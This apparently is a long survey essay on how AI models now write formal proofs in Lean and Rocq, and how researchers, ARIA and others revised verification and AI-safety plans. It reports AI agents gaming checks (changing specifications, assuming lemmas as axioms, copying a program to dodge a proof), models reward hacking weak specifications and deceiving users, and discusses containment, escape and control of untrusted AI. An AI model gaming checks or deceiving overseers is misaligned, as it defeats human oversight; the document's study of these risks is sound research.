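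Dodds nevertheless thought that the work had probably taken longer than doing it by hand. The agent occasionally misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on them. He needed his own experience to find and undo such mistakes. By his estimate, more than 60% of the code consisted of definitions, and Lean can't check whether those express what was intended. (His line counts suggest that the share was nearer half.) Even so, Dodds had changed his mind about what AI could do, and he expected cheap, automatic proofs to follow.

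A larger project went faster a few months later. Ilya Sergey, of the National University of Singapore, used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify a safety checker for Move, a programming language for financial contracts on blockchains. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the project came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. If that estimate is right, the work went roughly four to five times as fast with AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

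Arnaud Spiwack, who has a doctorate in formal proofs and has used Rocq for many years, tested the most ambitious version of the idea in *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026). He wrote the specifications for a small SAT solver and had an AI agent write nearly everything else. A SAT solver is a program that works out whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

This was considerably faster than writing both the program and its proof by hand, but Spiwack thought he would have finished sooner by writing the program without a proof. He was most impressed by how the agent maintained the proofs. When he changed the code, it updated the proofs to match, and when a proof needed a lemma in another file, it added the lemma there. When it concluded that a claim had no proof, it produced a counterexample and explained it well. His experience supports Donaldson's answer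 about changing programs, though the program was very small.

He found the specifications hard to write. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and he discovered that he had left parts of it out only after the agent had spent a long time trying to prove it. The parser and the command-line interface didn't really have a specification. Proofs also used perhaps a hundred times as much of his AI budget as code did, and a week's allowance rarely lasted two days.

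The agent also needed close supervision. It sometimes changed the specification or assumed a lemma as an axiom, and once it copied the entire program to avoid proving a revision correct. Breitner, by contrast, had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. The statements being proved were more vulnerable than Lean itself, and Spiwack recommends keeping the important ones separate from the proofs so that any change to them is easy to notice.

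Spiwack isn't convinced that generating programs from specifications is a good way to write software. A specification usually leaves open how the program does its job, so somebody still has to read the code to make sure it isn't absurdly slow. But he thinks proofs are getting easier to produce, and that it will become reasonable to use them where nobody would have considered it a few years ago. He doesn't think people will need less expertise, because writing specifications takes skills beyond programming. He acknowledges that his company sells such services.

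### A mathematician's change of mind

Kevin Buzzard, who uses Lean for mathematics, has changed his expectations considerably in two years. In October 2024, in *Can AI do mathematics?*, Buzzard (2024) told research mathematicians that they could sleep easy for now, but asked for how long. In an April 2025 post on the Lean users' Zulip chat (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), he called language models' answers to recent Putnam problems abysmal and argued that AI would need a trusted verifier to get much further.

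He was partly wrong about the verifier. Three months later, language models won olympiad gold with proofs in English. Models can produce correct proofs without Lean, but readers may still be unsure which ones are correct, as happened with the papers in OpenAI's release that had no Lean code.

Then Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he was mostly excited. He wrote that the result taught mathematicians essentially nothing about Fermat, because he was already 99.9% sure of the proof. He cared much more about what it implied for other work. If AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, it may soon check new research as it comes out. It could also expose papers that rest on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down properly.

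Buzzard didn't think the formalization had made his own project pointless. He had also promised to add basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide that would let people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's agents had followed an older proof, and he doubted the company would write such a guide.

Mathematicians also need less expertise in Lean than they used to. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) recounts taking a Lean course in late 2025 and probably being its worst student. About ten hours of classes were enough for him to check with confidence that AI had formalized his papers correctly. He and a collaborator began using language models to formalize their work in February 2026 and had two joint papers in Lean within a month. By November, more than a dozen others in their field had verified their own papers. Buzzard, introducing Taylor's account,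 wrote that in 2024 he probably wouldn't have believed it.

Buzzard still insists that people should check a theorem's statement. For the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and he wrote on Xena in November that he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable evidence, because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false. A proof would be much weaker evidence if a mistake in the statement could make the theorem easier to prove.

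In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, and they support large-scale formalization in principle. But they are deeply concerned by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They think doing so would waste resources at best and would more likely do lasting damage.

### Will verification become mainstream?

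Martin Kleppmann, who studies computer systems rather than proof tools, made the best-known prediction in December 2025. He argued that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering, mainly for economic reasons. For most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. For example, at a third of a day's work per line, a proof for 10,000 lines takes about 3,300 days. At $1,000 a day, the proof makes financial sense only if it prevents more than $3.3 million of damage. If AI cut the cost to a hundredth, the proof would need to prevent only $33,000 of damage, and far more programs would be worth verifying.

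A lower price may not be enough to persuade developers to pay for proofs, because, as Kleppmann points out, users bear much of the cost of bugs. If a $33,000 proof saves $200,000 in total, a developer who bears a tenth of the damage would save only $20,000 and would still refuse to pay for it.

He also argues that AI-written code creates a new need for proofs, since people can't carefully review it all. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, makes a similar case in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile several widely used databases, but in February 2026 AI couldn't yet prove it correct.

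De Moura already thought verification was worthwhile, but his view of how much software needs it and how practical it has become changed. Lorica interviewed him in October about how AI was making verification more accessible (*When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, 2026). De Moura still held that users need to trust only the kernel.

People have made similar predictions before. They argued that any bug could bring down a whole system, so only formal methods would allow much larger systems. The computer scientist Tony Hoare later asked why twenty years of these predictions had turned out wrong. Cook observes that two decades after Hoare's question, systems had grown far larger and formal methods still weren't common. Bowen (2025) likewise describes them as little used in practice except for safety and security. According to Paulson, however, verification has an essential role at Amazon,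 AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia.

This history counts against the claim that AI-written code will force developers to verify it, since developers have tolerated unverified code for decades. It counts less against Kleppmann's economic argument, because earlier forecasters assumed that companies would pay a high price for verification out of necessity, while he expects the price to fall. He thinks the main obstacle will soon be cultural, because engineers will have to realise that formal methods have become practical. He accepts that the challenge will move to specifications, but considers them vastly easier and quicker to write than handwritten proofs.

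Jason Hickey goes further, arguing that verification now saves labour because the proof kernel's checks let one person safely direct many AI agents. He built formal reasoning systems for about fifteen years, as a graduate student and then as a professor at Caltech. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that he directed agents to produce a verified compiler, a small system for running several tasks at once, and a processor design that he sent for manufacture. The work took five weeks of evenings and weekends, and he reviewed none of the proofs.

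Hickey is a specialist, and he doesn't claim that his results would generalise to other people. In the version of the chip that he measured, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which store one bit each, came from designs checked in Lean. The other 614 came from hardware code that agents had written directly. He also still leaves it to people to say what they want and to read what the agents proved.

De Moura argues that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the whole is correct by construction. A commenter on the programmers' forum Lobsters, in the discussion *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, called this a mistake. De Millo and colleagues had also denied that a big verification can be the sum of many small ones.

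De Moura's conclusion follows if the components share a specification that covers how they interact, but they often don't. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, a later essay from Dodds's company, Galois, reports dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C and related models. If the proofs for two components rely on different descriptions, they can't be combined until somebody shows that the descriptions agree. The essay treats proofs as abundant and these mismatches as one of the last bottlenecks.

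### The case for testing

Alperen Keles, an advocate of random testing, wrote a response to the enthusiasm of late 2025. Keles thinks testing will remain just as important as proof, but expects AI to make verification much more common and accepts that verification can work extremely well. Random testing found 79 bugs in the C compiler GCC and 202 in Clang, another C compiler, but only 2 in CompCert, the verified compiler, both in a part that nobody had verified.

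One reason is that a failed proof search reveals very little, since the theorem may be false or the search may have missed the proof. Random testing can quickly show that a theorem is false by finding a counterexample, which is why a random-testing tool is among the most popular packages for Rocq. AI agents can now do some of this work, and Spiwack's agent produced counterexamples. This weakens the case for a separate testing step, but the agent is still looking for failures, as a tester would.

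Speed is another problem. Proof assistants traditionally define a natural number as zero or the successor of another natural number, so 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of zero. This makes general proofs easy, but adding one million to one million can take millions of steps, where a processor needs only one. Developers can swap in ordinary machine arithmetic when they convert the program for real use, but this adds an assumption to the trusted base unless they prove that the two kinds of arithmetic agree.

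Keles's own answer is *verification-guided development*. Engineers write a simple version of a system and prove it correct, then write a fast version for customers. They run both on huge numbers of random inputs and compare the outputs. The proof covers only the simple version, so the fast one could still be wrong on an input that nobody tried. But people no longer have to work out the right answers for the tests by hand.

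A proof also needs a mathematical model of its subject, and good models are scarce for some properties. Keles's example is running time, which on a modern processor depends on what is already in fast memory and on which instructions the processor predicts will come next. Running two programs and timing them is much easier than proving which is faster. A Hacker News commenter objected that quite good models exist for many processors, and that the real difficulty is the tedious recalculation whenever a model changes. If so, AI may help, since it is suited to tedious, well-defined work. Somebody would still have to measure the real machine to check the model's accuracy.

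Keles's most serious objection is that most software has no formal specification, and much of it has no informal one either. The program itself is then the only full description of what it should do, so there is nothing independent to verify it against. AI can translate an English description into a formal specification, but a bad translation may allow behaviour that the description forbids, or forbid behaviour that it allows, and no checker can detect this.

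Kleppmann had suggested that AI could help people write specifications by translating between formal and ordinary language, and he considered the risk of losing something in translation manageable. Keles agrees that AI gives programmers a strong reason to write more specifications, because an agent can keep working until its code meets them. This argument is strongest for software whose users already know fairly precisely what they want, such as compilers and data formats. It is much weaker for a program whose owners have never decided what it should do in unusual cases, because they would have to decide that before an agent could prove anything useful about the program.

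## How have machine-learning and AI safety researchers changed their views?

AI safety researchers who work on formal verification expected AI to become good at proving theorems, and it has improved at least as fast as they forecast. But most of the researchers discussed here haven't become more ambitious as proofs have become easier to produce. Several want to secure the software around an AI system or make its work easier to check, and don't expect to guarantee what the system itself will do. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, redirected its own programme partly because AI was improving so quickly and partly because the programme's leaders had lost hope of a timely international agreement.

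### Forecasts from 2022 and 2024

In 2024 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had written a paper on provably safe AI with Max Tegmark, reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He believed this would lead to a flood of safety applications.

The first part of the forecast came true. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for research on economics and computation, reports that by early 2026 the best general-purpose models could translate a paper's definitions, theorems and proofs into Lean. Translating one paper used about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription, or roughly $50. The models still needed special tools, and a person had to check the translated statements. In November, AI went far beyond PhD level when Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

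The safety applications have come more slowly. Omohundro mainly wanted proofs about infrastructure, showing that software has no security holes and that hardware doesn't leak secrets. He argued that provable protections for the hardware AI runs on would let people put hard limits on an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself, but better provers don't supply that hardware. His long-term plan also requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he acknowledged that rogue systems might hide outside it in the meantime. He hasn't given up on the idea, and spoke about it again in a February seminar talk, *Provable AI Safety* (2026).

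In 2022, David Dalrymple drafted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early version of the ideas that became guaranteed safe AI. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled saying at the time that the whole plan would take 5 to 10 years. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, had said 30 to 60 years.

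Those forecasts point to 2027–2032 and 2052–2082, so neither has failed yet. Dalrymple was speaking from memory, but he certainly met similar doubts elsewhere. One commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the plan by two other researchers, expected the work to take closer to 60 years than 6. (Dalrymple goes by "davidad" online.)

AI has become much better at finding proofs, but the plan also needs a mathematical model of the world, and work on that is still mostly theoretical. In July Dalrymple expected a thesis of several hundred pages on such models to come out in September, and useful tools to follow by the end of 2027. He considered this on schedule, but he thought the schedule had become too slow, because the plan would have had to be ready already to keep anyone from deploying extremely dangerous AI.

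### Verified code instead of neural networks

Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants developers to stop assuming that they will deploy their most powerful neural networks. In his November 2025 talk, he proposed using the networks to discover new algorithms and knowledge, having them write what they had learned as verified programs, and deploying only the programs. He said that if Yoshua Bengio invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask Bengio to write it as code and then verify it, rather than send him along to steer.

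The proposal depends on how much of a network's knowledge can be turned into code. Tegmark observed that cats can't write programs, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into software. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so a system close to superintelligence could turn a great deal of its knowledge into code.

This is a guess from two data points, and one reason to doubt it is that some tasks have no known specification. A very intelligent AI might write a compact program to recognise pedestrians, but without a specification nobody could prove that the program works. People might at least be able to read it, which would be an improvement on a network with billions of numerical weights.

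Tegmark's group is trying out verification on the messaging app Signal. This will show how well AI can verify software that people designed, but it won't test the conjecture, because people already knew how to write a messaging app.

### Securing the software around AI

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on AI and formal methods, said in 2025 that he doesn't believe anyone could express good behaviour as a specification and prove that an AI meets it. He also thinks verifying the neural network itself is hopeless, at least in the time available.

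His main evidence is a 2024 study by Gross and colleagues, who proved how accurately some tiny networks perform a toy task. The computation needed to run their proofs grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. At that rate, doubling the width requires almost eight times as much computation, and a network 100 times as wide requires up to a million times as much. AI that finds proofs easily wouldn't solve this problem unless it found a different and much shorter kind of proof, because the computation is needed to run a proof even after it has been found.

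Dougherty therefore treats verification as one layer of protection among several. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but if the specification leaves out *side channels*, such as the time a computation takes or the power it draws, an attacker may still get in through them. He wants to strengthen the software that other safety plans rely on. One researcher who works on controlling untrustworthy AI told him that their plan depended heavily on SSH, a standard program for logging in to remote computers, and asked him to make sure it was secure. A more secure power grid might also slow down an AI that had escaped.

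Progress in theorem proving has made Dougherty more optimistic about containing a dangerous AI. Safety researchers used to warn against relying on containment, and he still thinks an arbitrarily powerful AI would escape. But he expects AI to become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous. During that period, people could let an AI affect the world only through programs it submits with proofs that they meet a given specification.

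In late 2025 Dougherty removed "guaranteed safe AI" from his newsletter's name. He still liked the 2024 paper, but he thought its programme was rather like science fiction and that the word "guarantee" hid the need for other layers of protection. He saw more value in fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody was doing. Omohundro disagrees with him about strategy, and once told him that he would rather close the gap between specifications and the real world than settle for layers of partial protection.

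### Making AI's work reviewable

Mike Dodds of Galois and Evan Miyazono coined the term *scalable formal oversight* for using formal methods to confine AI systems and audit what they produce. In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026), Max von Hippel argues that AI systems are becoming very capable and it may be impossible to ensure that they share human aims, so people need a way to check work from a system they don't trust. A proof checker provides one, because its verdict doesn't depend on the system's motives.

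Von Hippel thinks language models have largely overcome the usual objections that formal methods are hard to use and apply to too few problems. Researchers used to favour questions that an algorithm could always settle, but they can attempt much harder ones if AI can write proofs easily. In his free time, he used Harmonic's prover Aristotle to prove difficult theorems in information theory, linear algebra and group theory.

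He acknowledges that verified code can still do harm in ways its specification doesn't mention, that a very capable AI might find a bug in the proof checker, and that much of what people want from AI has nothing to do with code. As he points out in von Hippel's *Proofs, Not Prayers*, a short letter on the same subject, a proof requirement won't stop a model from teaching somebody how to make a chemical weapon. He believes the rest of the programme probably can't work in practice until there are better tools for writing specifications. He also has a commercial interest in the field, as co-founder of an autoformalization start-up.

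In the letter, he prefers this approach to a ban on advanced AI because a ban wouldn't stop people from running models they had already downloaded, and governments might break it in secret. He also prefers it to training models to refuse harmful requests, which he says fails because the same request can be harmless or criminal. A bank's engineer and a thief may both ask for help breaking into the bank's computers, and the thief can claim to be the engineer. This is a good objection to relying on refusals, but formal oversight doesn't solve the problem either, because a program for breaking into computers can meet its specification perfectly.

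Brando Miranda's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) starts from an everyday problem in Miranda's Stanford laboratory. Colleagues had noticed that models produce text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim the output and trust it. Students were sure they had found something but couldn't explain why. Miranda proposes that Lean check the long argument while people check the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Miranda thinks this wasn't practical five years ago but that AI agents have made it so.

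Miranda became more insistent after an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026. In an addendum, Miranda argued that informal review by experts won't keep up as AI-generated arguments go further beyond human ability.

This saves a great deal of reading for Fermat's Last Theorem, but much less for the classification of finite simple groups, with its thousands of lines of definitions. Miranda also suspects that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be described mathematically. The practical proposal works wherever the statement is much easier to check than the argument, whether or not that suspicion is correct.

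### Proofs as a training signal

Some AI developers value proofs mainly for their use in training. According to von Hippel, most companies that build AI for mathematics believe that solving mathematics will more or less solve everything else, and that they can move on to secure software later. He isn't sure they're right, because skill at olympiad problems may not carry over to software quickly enough. He therefore wants developers to train models directly on writing verified programs.

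He agrees that formal tasks suit reinforcement learning extremely well, because checking the answers by computer takes little computation. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) is one of many projects that build on this. If Lean can check each step of a proof as well as the whole, a model can learn even from a failed attempt that began well.

Dalrymple also saw proofs as good training material. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that AI companies were eager for hard new training tasks, and that verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol would be a good one. A model can sometimes pass a set of tests without solving the problem, a form of *reward hacking*. Reward hacking is much harder when the model must write a proof, because a proof has to cover every case.

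Tan's experiments show the limits of this argument, because the models found ways to earn rewards from weak specifications.

By July 2026 Dalrymple was urging AI companies to move away from reinforcement learning with automatic checks. He argued that if a model can sometimes pass a test by deception, rewarding it for passing will make it more deceptive. He blamed this for the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model that he called a pathological liar. His two positions are compatible if deception never helps a model get a proof accepted, which is true only when the specification is good enough.

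Training on proofs might also make AI more dangerous. A reader asked von Hippel whether his programme could make untrustworthy agents better programmers, and he said he was worried about this too. But he expected AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years anyway, and wasn't sure it would be any good at formal methods by then. He would rather advance formal methods so that people have some chance of staying in control, though he admitted he might be disastrously wrong.

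### Researchers who remained sceptical

One reviewer of *Davidad's Bold Plan* doubted Dalrymple's ideas from the start and still doubted them after talking to him. Dalrymple believed the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, but the reviewer found it very implausible that anyone could build a good enough simulation of the world that cheaply. The reviewer also doubted that researchers could prove the properties that matter, and that governments and companies would accept the drawbacks of using only proven systems.

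The reviewer proposed testing whether the plan could run a robot factory and prove it safe. Any useful version should be able to do this, but the reviewer didn't believe it could. Most of the technical work so far had gone into mathematical foundations. The reviewer would instead have started with small prototypes of the hardest parts, expecting them to fail and wanting to find out early.

Cheaper proofs address only part of this. They make it easier to prove properties once somebody has stated them in a good model of the factory, but somebody still has to build the model, and somebody has to be willing to pay for it.

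One of the two researchers who wrote the explanation was much more sympathetic but became less hopeful. About two years later, when o3 was new, this co-author still thought the plan was the only one that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the most dangerous period, but that it probably wouldn't be ready in time. The co-author gave the lack of any published demonstration, even a simple one in a video game, as the main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers, and also saw international coordination as an even bigger obstacle than before. ARIA later invited researchers to build prototypes in settings such as Atari games.

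The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is seeking *asymptotic guarantees*, which are theorems about how an AI would behave if its training ran to its theoretical limit. It combines these with evidence that real training gets close enough to that limit. The team chose this approach because it thinks that tests of current models may provide too little assurance and that full formal verification may be too hard to achieve.

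The team studies debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Ideally the honest side would win, but in some debates a dishonest AI can give an argument so tangled that finding the flaw takes far more work than making the argument. The team says it is a long way from being able to make a safety case using debate. AI mathematicians may be more useful here than in verifying whole systems, because such a safety case needs a new theorem, among other things.

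### ARIA changes course

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, started in 2024 under Dalrymple. According to Nora Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had two aims. The first was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that lets the AI's output through only after verification. The programme's three parts covered tools, machine learning and applications.

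ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme first. It had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the AI capabilities that the tools would need. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to have many of these capabilities soon. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should just stop, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed. The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside, about 30% of its budget, into tools.

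Dalrymple based this on the previous twelve months, in which every frontier model had been more capable than he expected. The trend measured by METR, an organisation that estimates how long a software task AI can complete, had also exceeded his expectations. This was evidence about AI's general ability with software, and only weak evidence about proofs in particular. But he turned out to be right about proofs too. Nine months later Claude, a general-purpose model, formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. He still believed in the programme's overall vision but had changed his mind about who needed to pay for the AI.

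ARIA then dropped a planned second phase of applications to software-controlled physical systems. Projects from the first phase continued. One project's team had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and had built mathematical models of the chains.

The reasons for this second cancellation were more complicated. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page explains that the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to users than a general-purpose chat service. Such a service would give the public little protection if anyone could get the same abilities in an unsafe way, so the plan relied on the hope that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. By 2026 ARIA considered this hope refuted. The agency attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, but it also depended on what companies chose to release.

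Ammann took over the programme in 2026, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. According to Ammann's revised plan, the programme put more money into tools, including some that help people audit specifications, because AI progress had sped up. It also turned to *societal resilience*, making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

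Resilience needs much less cooperation than gatekeepers, which prevent disaster only if nearly everyone with dangerous AI uses them. A verified firewall protects any power station that installs it, whatever other countries do. Dalrymple had suggested such a firewall in November 2025. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where AI helps more people carry out sophisticated attacks.

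The programme chose cybersecurity as its first application partly because verification had already worked there. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. In 2026 ARIA invited teams to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could, and other teams to attack the results.

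The new plan still requires some trust in AI. Ammann assumes that AI agents can do much of the verification work without anyone trusting them blindly, but she acknowledges that their usefulness depends on how reliable and well-behaved they are. One of her open questions is whether developers will still be able to steer the most capable models through 2030.

### Why Dalrymple changed his plan

Dalrymple still believes his original plan could work technically. In the July interview, he described keeping a superintelligent AI in a secure container and giving it only problems with a single best answer. The AI would have to prove that its answer was the best, so it couldn't hide anything in its choice. He thinks suitable containers could hold for another 20 or 30 years, but he estimates that such problems account for only 5–12% of GDP.

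His objection is political. From 2022 to 2025 he had assumed that international coordination would get everyone with enough computing power to follow his method or an equivalent. At the end of 2025 Reuters reported that China had a major project to end its dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. Even if the project fails, he thinks China's leaders have less reason to agree to slow down as long as they have good reason to think it might succeed.

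Dalrymple thinks that countries would find it easy to cooperate if everyone believed the chance of catastrophe was 50% or more. He says that people have become less worried since about 2024, so some companies and governments would rather race than have everyone slow down. He still thinks a narrower agreement is possible, in which the United States and China would allow only vetted organisations to use their most capable models but continue to compete in other ways.

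Davidad's own estimate of the risk was above 70% in 2022, according to the introduction to the interview. In January 2026, in Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions in davidad's understanding*, he put it at 5–8%, which he called unacceptable. By July it was below 5%.

davidad explained the change in his *Dialogue* with Gabriel Alfour, also from January. As a young man he believed that an AI with superhuman abilities in every field would also be superhumanly moral. He lost that confidence after Google DeepMind built systems that mastered board games without studying any human play, because they showed that strategic skill could develop without any moral understanding. In 2025 he partly returned to his old view. Language models learn almost every human concept on the way to becoming capable, and he now thinks the best ones have learned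 what it means to be good.

Much of his evidence comes from long conversations with the models, and he admits he can't pass it on to others. He also points to research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to write insecure code caused it to praise Hitler when asked about politics. He takes this to mean that models represent good and evil along a single scale, so training in one virtue should improve the others. The experiment supports a link between different kinds of bad behaviour, but it is also worrying, because a narrow mistake in training can evidently do wide damage.

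Alfour wasn't persuaded. He said that language models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people phrase the question, and regularly try to deceive him. He also thought that long conversations with a model change the user by strengthening ideas that haven't been tested in the real world. Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users, and that they don't reliably act on the understanding of goodness he sees in them. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov found Dalrymple's change of view strange because he thought Dalrymple understood the dangers of AI better than almost anyone.

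Dalrymple grew less worried about risk because of how the models talked and behaved, not because of AI's progress in theorem proving, although that progress made his machine-learning phase unnecessary. He now works on an agenda he calls *Alignment with Awakening*, which aims to make AI systems wiser, partly by having them judge their own behaviour during training.

His original plan relied on proofs because nobody could trust the AI. He now expects both rogue and well-behaved AI systems to exist, and hopes the well-behaved ones will use proofs to show one another that they can cooperate safely. Safeguarded AI is building a database called Kolm in which very large numbers of agents could work on proofs together. In July, Kolm was at an early stage, with plans to import proofs that Lean had already checked.

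## Do cheaper proofs make specifications the main cost?

Cheaper proofs probably do make specifications the main cost for much software. As proofs get cheaper, the work people still have to do makes up a larger share of the total cost, so specification can become the main cost without getting more expensive. How much this matters depends on the size of the remaining cost, which is modest for a compiler, whereas nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a web browser.

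### What remains when proofs are cheap

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a concurrent queue, a list that several threads can add to and remove from at the same time. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, somebody has to choose a definition of "correct" and a set of assumptions, and each combination gives a different theorem. "Correct" might mean only that the queue never corrupts memory, or that items come out in the order they went in, or that one stalled thread can't hold up the rest. The assumptions include whether the computer can run out of memory and which operations happen in a single indivisible step.

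Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that expertise still matters. But *Getting Started*, a tutorial for F*, a language for writing verified programs, similarly concentrates on how to direct AI agents and confirm that the result is what the user intended.

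Suppose that proving a system correct takes 20 person-years, and that specifying it and modelling its surroundings takes 2. Specification and modelling are then 9% of the 22 person-year total. If AI reduces the proof work a hundredfold, to 0.2 person-years, specification and modelling still take 2 person-years but become 91% of the new total of 2.2.

In general, if specification and modelling cost S, the proof costs P, and proofs become k times cheaper:

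> total cost = S + P/k

The total cost can't fall below S, so it can shrink by at most a factor of (S + P)/S, which here is 22/2, or 11. The hundredfold fall in proof costs already cuts the total by a factor of 10, and free proofs would raise that only to 11. Specification becomes the larger cost once k is greater than P/S.

### Recorded costs

Few projects have recorded the effort spent on specification and on proof separately, but the seL4 team did. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports 7 person-months for the kernel's two formal models and 11 person-years for the proof, excluding work on general tools. The team also wrote a capDL specification, which describes the kernel more abstractly, in terms of which components hold which access rights. Writing it took 7.2 person-months, and proving that it agreed with the existing specification took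 17.2.

| Project | Specification (person-months) | Proof (person-months) | Specification's share | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 24 | 240 | 9% | 11-fold |
| seL4 correctness | 7 | 132 | 5% | 20-fold |
| capDL | 7.2 | 17.2 | 30% | 3.4-fold |

For capDL, specification would become the larger share of the work if proofs took 2.4 times less work. For seL4's correctness proof, the proof work would have to shrink by a factor of about 19. The capDL proof probably took less work because it only had to connect two mathematical descriptions and didn't involve C code.

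The seL4 figures may understate the effort spent on specification. During the first stage of the proof, the team made about 500 changes to the two models, roughly half of them because of errors in the algorithms or design. The figures include this stage under proof, although it also improved the specifications.

It's also unclear whether work on invariants counts as specification or proof. The team spent about 80% of that stage, or 6.4 person-years, establishing them. Someone has to think of an invariant before it can be proved, which is rather like writing a specification. If all of that effort counted as specification, the largest possible saving on seL4 would be less than twofold. This assumption is extreme, since much of the effort went into proving the invariants once the team had thought of them. But it shows that the argument depends heavily on whether AI can find both invariants and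 proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a report on using AI agents to build verified security software, also lists formulating invariants as one of the main tasks in verification.

### An operating system verified with AI

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) gives the most detailed cost record from the AI era. The two MIT researchers used Claude to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching operating system with a 6,657-line kernel. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus some computer rental. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, that is under seven person-months.

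The whole project therefore took no more human time than seL4's two formal models. The comparison is rough because the systems and theorems differ, but it suggests that AI has also reduced the effort of specification. If so, the assumed example is too pessimistic, because it keeps that effort fixed.

Easier proofs are one reason that specifications may take less work. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich weren't sure about a specification, they had an agent try to prove it, expecting the proof to fail. They could then see what to fix from where it failed. Finding mistakes this way would have wasted a lot of work if they had written the proofs by hand. AI can also draft specifications directly. *Specula* (2026) aims to do this by using agents to write formal models of system code.

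The researchers still typed 6,058 prompts, totaling about three times as much text as their paper. Most prompts were short, such as a request to finish a particular proof. In the long ones, the researchers settled design questions, often by telling an agent which abstraction to use or rejecting one it had proposed.

Agents were good at proving things about a function once it had a clear specification, but bad at choosing abstractions. For the file system, for example, they described everything in terms of raw disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish. They completed the proofs after the researchers made them describe files and directories instead. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each, which the researchers put down to not having fully understood the problem when they set it.

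Changing existing specifications took longer than any other part of the process. Strengthening the guarantee for one system call could affect many other files, and the researchers often found the next problem only after fixing the last, with each round taking about an hour.

The agents still wrote far more proof than specification, with about 446,000 lines of proof about the kernel's functions and 85,000 lines of specifications for them. People didn't have to check most of those specifications carefully, because they can trust the final theorem without trusting them. If two of the specifications conflicted, the proof of the final theorem would fail.

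The final theorem describes what can appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. It depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, plus about 21,000 lines from an existing model of the RISC-V processor. About 3,000 of the project's own lines describe memory and devices, nearly twice the roughly 1,600 that describe the desired behaviour.

The researchers also had to check that their model matched real machines. They ran 77 tests on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies. In their model, for example, the disk always handled requests in the order it received them, but the emulator's disk could reorder them. A better theorem prover wouldn't have revealed this, because nothing was wrong with the proof.

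Specifications can also delay a project without taking much labour. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes how one researcher used AI agents to build and verify a small JavaScript engine in four weeks. In one phase, a coordinating agent wrote the specifications, then gave groups of functions to other agents, usually about six at a time. Those agents could work on their proofs in parallel because the specifications already fixed what each function had to do.

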